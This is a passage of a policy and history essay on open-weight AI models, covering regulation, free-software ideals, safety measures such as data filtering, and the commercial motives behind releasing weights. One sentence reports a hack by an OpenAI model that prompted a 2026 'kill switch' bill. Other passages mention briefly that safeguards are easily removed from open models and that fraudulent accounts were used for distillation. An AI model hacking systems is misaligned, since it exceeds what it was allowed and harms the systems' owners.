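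Other opponents argued more from principle that the law should punish people who misuse a technology rather than those who develop it. Their argument resembles the deepfake contributors' comparison with paint. The rule is reasonable for general-purpose tools whose harms are limited and whose users the police can find. It offers less protection against a catastrophe, because convicting the person who caused it would not undo it.

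Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for another reason. He objected to judging models by their size and cost, because a small model might be just as dangerous in a risky setting. In 2025 he signed a milder law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not require them to keep a model under control after releasing it.

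### Washington's wait and Europe's exemption

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency that advises the American president, published a report that President Biden had requested in an executive order the previous year. It advised against restricting open weights for the time being. The NTIA reached this view by comparing the marginal risks of open models with their benefits, not by treating openness as a right. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, test models, decide in advance which warning signs would matter, and be ready to act on them.

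The NTIA's advice was mostly a practical judgement, but it still rested on an assumption about what to do while the evidence was incomplete. The agency let releases continue in the meantime, which makes sense if dangers grow gradually enough for officials to notice them. If one release adds a great deal of danger at once, monitoring will reveal it too late, so the advice depended on the government being able to test models before release. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, though the case for monitoring didn't depend on it.

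The EU's AI Act favours open models, within limits. It normally requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models, but it exempts those who publish the weights and information about the model's design under a free and open-source licence. Lawmakers reasoned that such releases help research and innovation, and that these developers already disclose much of what the documents would contain.

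The exemption still requires developers to respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Publishing weights reveals little about the data, so lawmakers didn't accept it as a substitute for the summary. The exemption also doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Small open projects therefore get some relief from paperwork, but developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks even if they publish the weights.

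### The American proposals of 2026

The American debate resumed in the summer of 2026 with several conflicting proposals. In July, after a hack by an OpenAI model, House sponsors introduced a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models (Baeza Garcia (2026), *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Another bill would promote American open-source models while warning about Chinese ones (The Star (2026), *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI*).

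Meanwhile, the White House was preparing to exempt open models from its voluntary safety reviews, three people familiar with the plan told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) for *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. They said the reviews would concentrate on the most advanced American models, such as those from OpenAI and Anthropic. The exemption made some sense as a way to use limited staff, since open models were then less capable. But a review before release matters most for open weights, because nobody can recall them.

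The House bill's kill switch raised objections of both principle and practice. Hall (2026), in *The FSF's Warning on AI Kill Switches*, reports that the Free Software Foundation asked who would control such switches and whether users would have any say. This is a question of principle, since Stallman's movement began as a protest against software that obeys someone other than its user. The practical objection is that users can remove a switch built into a downloadable model or the program that runs it, as the deepfake contributors had pointed out about filters. A power to block releases avoids this problem because the government uses it while the developer still has the only copy.

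Such a power would revive the dispute over whether code is speech, which Daniel Bernstein took to court in the 1990s. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech. The argument that they are seems weaker than it is for code, because nobody writes weights or reads them to learn another person's ideas. Vagle still wants any licensing system to have First Amendment protections, which in other areas of speech include short deadlines for officials and quick court review. These protections would keep the government from delaying a release indefinitely without proving that the model was dangerous, and a well-run safety review could work within them.

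A dispute over a narrower California law shows that free-software supporters don't all agree about what their principles require. Under the state's AI Transparency Act, companies that license image, audio or video generators must require users to keep the feature that marks the output as AI-generated, and must revoke the licence of anyone they know has disabled it. In 2026 GitHub said that the revocation rule conflicts with open-source licensing principles. Kühn (2026) called GitHub's claim a mistake in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, written for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that defends copyleft.

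The GNU licence also ends for people who break its terms, so revocation alone can't be the problem. GitHub has a better argument based on Freedom 1, which lets users change a program, including by removing a feature they dislike. But a company that invokes free-software principles may also want to avoid the cost of complying. Kühn suspected the AI companies of misdirecting legislators.

The idea of banning Chinese open models faced the most practical obstacles. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, compared the arguments for a ban with those American politicians had used against TikTok. The government could pressure app stores and TikTok's owner, but people who have downloaded a model's weights can run them without any company's help. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls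 can still work at certain chokepoints. In November, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, were still asking what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

### The fear of gatekeepers

Defenders of open models often appeal to the history of free software. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) traces open source to programmers at MIT who resented having to pay or deal with companies such as AT&T and Xerox. Lambert and Xu credit Linux with breaking Microsoft's monopoly and see open models as the only counterweight to Anthropic and OpenAI. They answer "No" to the question of whether AI changes any of this.

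That answer is too quick, because the security record of open-source software doesn't fully apply to model weights. Lambert and Xu accept that the security risks of very capable open models are worth monitoring. But they worry that rules meant for something else could accidentally restrict open source, so they are wary even of regulation that falls well short of a ban.

They are more persuasive about power. A company that runs a closed model can raise its price, change how it behaves or refuse a customer. Lambert and Xu complain that Anthropic reduced its best model's abilities when people used it to improve rival models. A government can also take a closed model away from millions of people by ordering one company to withdraw it. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals everywhere from using Anthropic's most advanced models, and the restriction lasted almost three weeks. A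 foreign business that had downloaded an open model could have kept using it.

For people living under dictatorships, control of AI by a company or a government may be dangerous. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* argues that open models let activists fight authoritarianism, and accuses the top AI companies of trying to stop a technology that would empower the public. An activist who runs a model on her own laptop doesn't have to trust a foreign company with her questions, or hope that it will keep serving her country. A government's hackers can also run the model in secret, without relying on a foreign company, so open weights don't favour dissidents in every respect.

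The best reason to take resistance to limits seriously is that people who decide what the public may have can make mistakes and serve their own interests, and outsiders often can't see how they decided. OpenAI's critics made this complaint about GPT-2, and companies and governments have far more to gain from controlling today's models. Officials given the power to block dangerous models might also use it against models that merely embarrass them.

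But the argument is mainly about who should decide, and on what terms. It supports public criteria, outside testers and a right of appeal, rather than leaving the decision to a company's own staff. It does not show that developers should publish every model. A developer that publishes a dangerous model also decides for everyone else, including people who didn't want the release and can't reverse it.

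### Limits that developers have accepted

Some developers have looked for ways to release weights without releasing every ability. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants the American government to make this a national priority. Users can often easily remove safeguards from open models, and most of the capable open models are Chinese, so he expects the United States to lose influence over the field if it only tries to restrict such models.

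EleutherAI, which had opposed leaving decisions about language models to a few companies, worked with the UK's AI Security Institute on one such method. In 2025 their researchers removed text about dangerous biology from a model's training data so that the model never learned it. The filtered models were much harder to retrain for dangerous biology and did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. However, a user who had the missing information could still put it in a prompt and ask the model to work with it.

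Filtering is easier to reconcile with free software than BLOOM's licence is. Users may still run the filtered model for any purpose and change it as they like, so Freedom 0 is intact. The researchers did give up the older hacker ethic's belief that more information is always better. Filtering can also hinder legitimate users, since a scientist working on vaccines may need some of the same biology.

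OpenAI took another precaution before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. After postponing the release to allow more time for safety tests, its staff retrained a copy to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and hacking, as a determined attacker might. They concluded that the copy still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk and added little to what other open models could do. This approach addresses the risk that people will modify a model after release by having the developer try the modifications first. But it depends on the staff being at least as good as future attackers, who may have better methods and will have more time.

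The research by Anthropic and AE Studio that Amodei cited in 2026 aims to confine knowledge of a dangerous subject to one part of a model, which a developer can remove before publishing the rest. The developer could keep the full version on its own servers for vetted scientists, which would reduce the burden that filtering places on people with good reasons to use the knowledge. The method would have to keep dangerous knowledge from leaking into the rest of the model, and outsiders would have to check that it had. The developer would still decide which scientists get access.

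## Was it the ideals or commercial interest?

A company may publish a model's weights because it believes in openness, follows the customs of science, or expects to profit. The release looks the same in each case, but what the company withholds and what it does when sharing becomes expensive can show which motive explains it.

### What each explanation predicts

People who believe in openness can be expected to share before anyone rewards them, keep sharing when it is against their interests, and let others use their work as freely as they use other people's. Academic custom, as Merton described it, requires less, since scientists share their findings in return for credit but don't have to give anyone a finished product. Companies seeking commercial advantage can be expected to give away whatever raises demand for the things they sell, and keep the rest.

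| Practice | Belief in openness | Academic custom | Commercial advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the web | Copy, and share the copies | Copy what the research needs, and cite it | Copy what is cheap, and keep it private |
| Publishing research | Publish even if rivals benefit | Publish for credit | Publish until secrecy is worth more |
| Releasing weights | Release the best model, for any purpose | Release what others need to check a result | Release what helps to sell something else |
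| Others training on a model's outputs | Allow it | Allow it, with credit | Forbid it to rivals |

Commercial interest can explain secrecy as well as sharing. *Language Models as a Challenge for Business Ethics* sets out the case for secrecy, because models are expensive to develop and a company may never earn the money back if rivals can copy its model. To explain either choice, commercial interest must also predict which companies will share and which won't. The economics of complements partly does this.

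### How a free model sells chips

Complements are products that people usually buy together, such as cars and petrol. When one becomes cheaper, people want more of the other. In Joel on Software's *Strategy Letter V* (2002), the programmer Joel Spolsky argued that a company should therefore try to push down the price of whatever its customers buy alongside its own product, ideally until many suppliers offer interchangeable versions. He thought IBM was spending millions on open-source software because it was becoming a consulting firm, and customers who pay less for software have more left for consultants.

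Models and chips are complements because running a model requires chips. Suppose ten companies are each considering an AI project that would be worth $10,000 to the first, $20,000 to the second, and so on up to $100,000. Each company goes ahead if the project is worth at least what it costs.

| | Model costs $40,000 | Model is free | Model is free, computing costs more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of computing | $30,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
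| Total cost of a project | $70,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Companies that go ahead | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Total spent on computing | $120,000 | $240,000 | $300,000 |
| Total spent on the model | $160,000 | $0 | $0 |

Making the model free doubles spending on computing, because four more companies can now justify the project. The chip maker can earn even more by raising its price, although it loses two customers. When the model cost $40,000, the same increase would have reduced the chip maker's earnings, because only two companies would have paid the combined price of $90,000. The chip maker ends up with some of the money that used to go to the model's owner.

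But the free model has to be good. If it were so weak that each project was worth a third as much, only two companies would go ahead at the original price of computing, and they would spend $60,000.

Nvidia is the clearest real example. In its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (August 2026), the company reported that data centres brought in $89 billion of its $96 billion in revenue that quarter. DIGITIMES puts its planned spending on open models at $26 billion, less than a third of that quarter's data-centre revenue. *Nvidia bets on open models to lift GPU usage* (Liang, 2026) reports that Nvidia also paid $6 billion to license the technology of Poolside, an AI start-up, and hire about 100 of its engineers. In August, Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Companies can use the model without paying Nvidia, but it runs on a single graphics processor, the kind of chip Nvidia sells (International Business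 Times, *Nvidia Unveils New Open-Source AI Model*, 2026). Nvidia launched the larger Nemotron 4 in early December (Martindale, *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*, 2026).

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that open-source models had "really fueled the adoption of AI in enterprises around the world", according to CIO Dive.

Open models also protect Nvidia from its largest customers. Three direct buyers accounted for 54% of its revenue in the quarter to April 2026, as 鲍 (Bao) points out in *英伟达开源战略升级*, though some may be equipment makers or cloud companies buying for others. Amazon and Google design their own AI chips. Nvidia's chips are easier to replace in a data centre that runs one company's models than in thousands of firms running different ones. The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Underscores Support for Open-Source AI, a Boon for Hardware Spending*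 adds that closed labs have less money to put into chips of their own when customers don't pay them.

Yet Nvidia has also invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI labs, and its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that it benefits from growing use of both closed and open models. Supporting whatever increases demand for its chips fits commercial interest much better than a belief in openness, whatever Huang personally thinks. This explanation works less well for a company such as DeepSeek, which doesn't sell chips.

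### Whether open AI entrenches large firms

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West took this reasoning further in a 2024 article in *Nature*. They argued that large companies have often used open-source software to strengthen their hold on a market, and now use talk of "open" AI in the same way. In an interview with the AI Now Institute, which she directs, West gave two older examples. IBM invested a billion dollars in Linux because it feared Microsoft's dominance in operating systems, and Google opened Android to compete with Apple's iPhone.

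Their main reason is that a large AI model requires data, labour, development software and a lot of computing power, and a company that publishes weights doesn't hand over the rest. They conclude that even complete openness can't by itself spread power over AI more widely or make its developers answer to the public, though it may do good in other ways. Their conclusion appears in Osborne's 2025 Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Business of Open-Sourcing Artificial Intelligence*.

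Cailean Osborne's own figures support much of this. Nvidia had between 70% and 90% of the market for AI chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated cloud computing. In 2023 those three supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that AI startups raised, and much of that money returned to them as payment for computing. On Hugging Face, 1% of models received 99% of the downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) likewise finds that openness alone does not distribute power, because computing, data and expertise create hierarchies among open developers too.

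Lee, Li and Widder (2026) show in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* how a company can gain influence over a project that stays open. They studied 7,681 changes to llama.cpp, a free program that lets people run models on their own computers. Its Vulkan code is meant to work with any maker's graphics chips. Nvidia's engineers did almost none of the work on that code before late 2024 and about half by 2026, and one of their additions used a feature found only in Nvidia's chips. Another contributor immediately asked whether a version for other chips could follow. Meanwhile, outsiders wrote most of the code that makes llama.cpp run well on Nvidia's system, which improved Nvidia's product at no cost to the company.

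The modest claim that openness won't spread power on its own is well supported. Showing that "open" AI makes concentration *worse* is harder, because it requires comparing today's world with one where every strong model is closed. Chinese open models have brought new competition to OpenAI and Anthropic, even if many of their users still run them on Nvidia's chips. The argument is also about effects, so it can't settle what anyone believed, since a volunteer who improves llama.cpp out of conviction may still enrich Nvidia.

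### Forty-three donations to the Linux Foundation

Osborne looked at motives more directly by asking why companies give AI software away. In *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he studied 43 programs that companies donated between May 2018 and October 2022 to two foundations run by the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. A donor gives up sole control of the program, and the foundation takes over tasks such as marketing and legal compliance.

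Companies usually describe such gifts as making AI more democratic. Osborne compared their announcements with their earlier pitches to the foundation, surveyed the programs' maintainers, and interviewed ten donors and two foundation employees. People from 16 of the 43 projects responded to the survey. All of them said that attracting outside contributors was an important reason for donating, 75% wanted to improve their company's reputation, and 63% said it mattered that the program might become an industry standard.

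One maintainer told Osborne that his company kept doing the same work as before but expected to benefit from "a community helping us achieve our own goals". Customers can also push a firm towards openness. Clients of a consultancy that had written a program called Kedro worried that nobody would maintain it if the team disappeared, and a team member doubted that senior managers would have agreed to publish the code without this pressure.

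Individual developers, who had started 38% of the donations compared with 44% for managers, gave less calculating reasons. Several said they wanted to give something back to a community whose software they used every day. One said his team had donated its program "just for our own satisfaction". Others hoped for better jobs, or wanted to keep a project going after they left the company.

The best-known donation was PyTorch, software that many researchers use to build models, which Meta handed over in September 2022. Three of Osborne's interviewees, none of them from Meta, suspected that Meta wanted to eliminate TensorFlow, Google's competing program. A later study by Yue and Nagle, which Osborne cites, found that chip makers contributed more to PyTorch after the change and Meta contributed less. Meta may simply have saved money by letting companies that needed PyTorch do more of the work.

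The questionnaire had too few respondents for its percentages to be very reliable, and people with good experiences may have been more likely to answer. Osborne discloses that he worked part-time for the Linux Foundation. Some companies may also have barred their staff from discussing strategy. He warns that the results may not apply to models. No company he knew of had given a model to a neutral foundation, which is a sign that companies treat models differently from the tools used to build them.

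### Who shared before it paid

People shared code and data long before companies found sharing useful. The TX-0 programmers had no market for their tools, and Stallman left a paid job to write software he meant to give away. EleutherAI's founders were unpaid, and one family's foundation funded Common Crawl for most of its existence. Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp in March 2023 with a manifesto about putting AI "in the hands of users", and didn't start a company to support it until that June.

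Large companies mostly arrived later. Google released TensorFlow in 2015 and Meta released PyTorch in 2016. According to Osborne's count, companies hosted 67% of the AI software libraries in a Linux Foundation database by January 2022. Even then, the most downloaded library was scikit-learn, which researchers at a French public institute develop with more than two thousand volunteers.

Commercial advantage therefore can't explain how the practice began, though some of the volunteers surely hoped their work would lead to a job. Academic custom explains only part of it. In 2007 machine-learning researchers were already posting papers freely but often didn't share their programs, and the campaigners who wanted to change this borrowed arguments from the open-source movement.

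### What happened when openness became expensive

Companies have mostly become less open as what they shared became more valuable, which is what commercial interest predicts. OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights when it made the model its first product. Google DeepMind delayed strategic papers once it was competing with ChatGPT. Zhipu replaced a standard open-source licence with its own terms as its models improved.

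Safety complicates the comparison, because a sincere believer in openness may still withhold something dangerous. Connor Leahy withheld his copy of GPT-2 and went on to co-found EleutherAI. But fear of misuse doesn't explain why most AI companies now hide where their training text came from.

Organisations that exist to promote openness have a better record. The Wikimedia Foundation pays for the traffic from AI crawlers, and fewer people visit Wikipedia, yet it hasn't tried to restrict reuse of the text. Common Crawl has so far refused to forbid AI training, even under legal threat from publishers. Both had less to lose than OpenAI, since neither sells a model, and their supporters would probably object if they changed course. But norms work partly through such criticism, so the pressure doesn't make their conduct insincere.

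Hugging Face's motives are harder to classify. It reportedly turned down $500 million from Nvidia so that no single investor could influence its decisions. Either principle or commercial interest could explain the refusal. Hugging Face makes its money as the place where competing companies share their models, and those companies would trust it less if one of them had influence over it.

### Taking freely and sharing less: distillation

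Labs that train on other people's writing without asking generally forbid others to train on their models' outputs. The terms of use of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google bar customers from using a model's outputs to develop a competing one. The labs are worried about distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's answers.

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek later wrote that R1 was not trained on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its training text came from the web, which by then contained a lot of AI-written text. A developer that scrapes the web today will therefore do some small amount of distillation, even if it doesn't intend to.

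A year later, Anthropic made more detailed accusations. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is roughly 670 per account. The three companies are based in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusation in a long-running dispute over "where fraud ends and industry standard practice begins". By July the Trump administration was making similar accusations.

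Anthropic calls distillation legitimate and notes that labs routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects to who distilled Claude and how, saying that the accused labs broke terms they had agreed to and evaded a restriction on where people may use Claude. By contrast, someone who puts an essay on an open web page has made no agreement with its readers.

This difference is real, but the labs' own conduct makes it smaller. AI crawlers have ignored some websites' refusals to be crawled, and Anthropic downloaded millions of pirated books. A lab also has a weaker claim to its model's sentences than a novelist has to a novel, because American copyright protects only works with a human author. This is partly why the labs have to rely on contracts.

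A lab can also argue that distillation produces a direct substitute for its model, while a chatbot does not replace the books it was trained on. The publishers suing OpenAI dispute the claim about chatbots. In the ROSS case, an appeals court ruled against a company that had trained on a competitor's text to build a rival product. The labs can cite this ruling against distillers, but newspapers can also cite it against the labs.

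In Anthropic's July post, Dario Amodei wrote that distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese labs build better models than their limited supply of chips would otherwise allow and brings them to within a few months of the American leaders. This argument doesn't depend on ownership, and someone could accept it and still think that all information should be free among friendly countries. It justifies stopping labs backed by a hostile government, but the terms of use apply equally to an honest start-up in Ohio. The simplest explanation for restricting the start-up is that a company doesn't want to train its own competitors.

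The companies that signed Nvidia's open letter that month took the other side, at least in principle, and placed distillation in the same tradition as open-source software. The two are only loosely related, because free-software programmers shared code that its authors had chosen to release, while a distiller learns from a product whose owner has forbidden it. Distillation is closer to the older hacker habit of taking things apart whether or not the owner allowed it.

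The signatories objected only to "unlawful" extraction, without saying whether breaking a company's terms of use counts. This made the letter easier to sign for companies whose terms forbid rivals to distil their models. OpenAI and Google were not among the original signatories but signed over the following weekend. Amodei did not sign. He wanted a crackdown, but he could still agree with the letter's recommendation that "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" should deal with the problem, because the phrase doesn't rule one out.

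DeepSeek's position is more consistent than its accusers'. It released R1 on terms that expressly let people distil it. If the accusations are true, DeepSeek used their outputs without permission, but it allows others to use its own. It is not fully consistent, though, because it hasn't released its training data.

The same imbalance exists in the maintenance of shared software. Lee and colleagues found that companies did only 6.7% of the work needed to make their own models run on llama.cpp. Volunteers and the program's core team did most of the rest. One would expect both believers in openness and scientists who wanted others to check their results to help with this work.

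### Developers in other countries

On the whole, developers who grew up outside the United States release models much as American developers do, which is evidence against the idea that the ideals of American hackers lead developers to release them. By March 2026 llama.cpp supported 36 model designs from Chinese companies, about twice as many as from the large American technology firms. Companies in South Korea, Japan, Canada, Israel and the United Arab Emirates had contributed one or two each.

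This partly supports the commercial explanation. A lab that is behind the leaders, and that foreign customers may not trust with their data, can win users by letting them run its model themselves. American labs in a similar position have done the same. Meta, for example, published its weights while trying to catch up with OpenAI.

It isn't a clean test, though, because Chinese programmers had encountered the ideals well before DeepSeek existed. They learned their trade on Linux and GitHub, like programmers elsewhere, and companies such as Baidu and Tencent were donating software to the Linux Foundation by August 2018. DeepSeek's founder also described sharing as a matter of culture and respect. A better test would need developers who had never used open-source software, and there are hardly any.

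Some governments outside the United States pay for open models because they don't want to depend on American or Chinese companies, a motive that none of the three explanations covers. Singapore's national AI programme built its open SEA-LION models to handle the languages and cultures of Southeast Asia better than foreign models do. Japan is working with Nvidia on a data centre for training open models. Nvidia has a commercial interest in such projects because it sells governments the chips.

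### A mixed account, and what would count against it

The evidence best fits the view that ideals and commercial interest play different roles. Ideals motivate people to start projects without pay and provide reasons that colleagues and customers accept. Commercial interest then determines which projects a company keeps funding and which parts of them it keeps open.

Osborne's donations often seem to have started with a developer who believed in giving something back, and managers approved them because they wanted outside help or a better reputation. Something similar may have happened at Netscape. In Joel on Software, Spolsky explained why publishing the browser's code made commercial sense, but admitted that the managers may not have known what they were doing. He wrote that the developers were "hackers, not economists" and may have hit on a profitable strategy by accident.

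The llama.cpp project followed much the same course. Individuals contributed about 65% of the accepted changes in its early months but only about 30% by 2026, as companies and the core team took over more of the work. Gerganov's company had investors but no lasting source of income, and in February 2026 he and his team became employees of Hugging Face. Commercial interest changed who maintains the code and whose chips it suits best, but the code is still free under the same licence because nobody needed to change that.

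Scikit-learn counts against the strong claim that commercial interest decided which open projects survived. It has lasted for well over a decade without any company in charge, and so have Debian and Wikipedia, though all three need money and get some of it from companies. The claim is easier to defend if it covers only what companies do.

It may also be out of date about recruitment. OpenAI needed its promise of openness to attract researchers in 2015. It stopped explaining its best models in 2023 and has had little trouble hiring since, though pay is now so high that it is hard to tell what applicants would otherwise want. If labs that publish find it no easier to hire than equally rich labs that don't, the ideals no longer attract many recruits.

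A cynic can find a selfish reason, after the fact, for anything a company gives away, so the mixed account has to predict what companies will do. It implies that Nvidia would keep its best models closed if it began to earn more from them than from the chips they help to sell. It also implies that no leading lab will let rivals train on its outputs while it depends on selling access to its model. If Nvidia kept releasing its best models anyway, or a leading lab lifted its ban on such training and kept it lifted as its sales fell, belief in openness would have to be a much stronger force inside companies than the record so far suggests.
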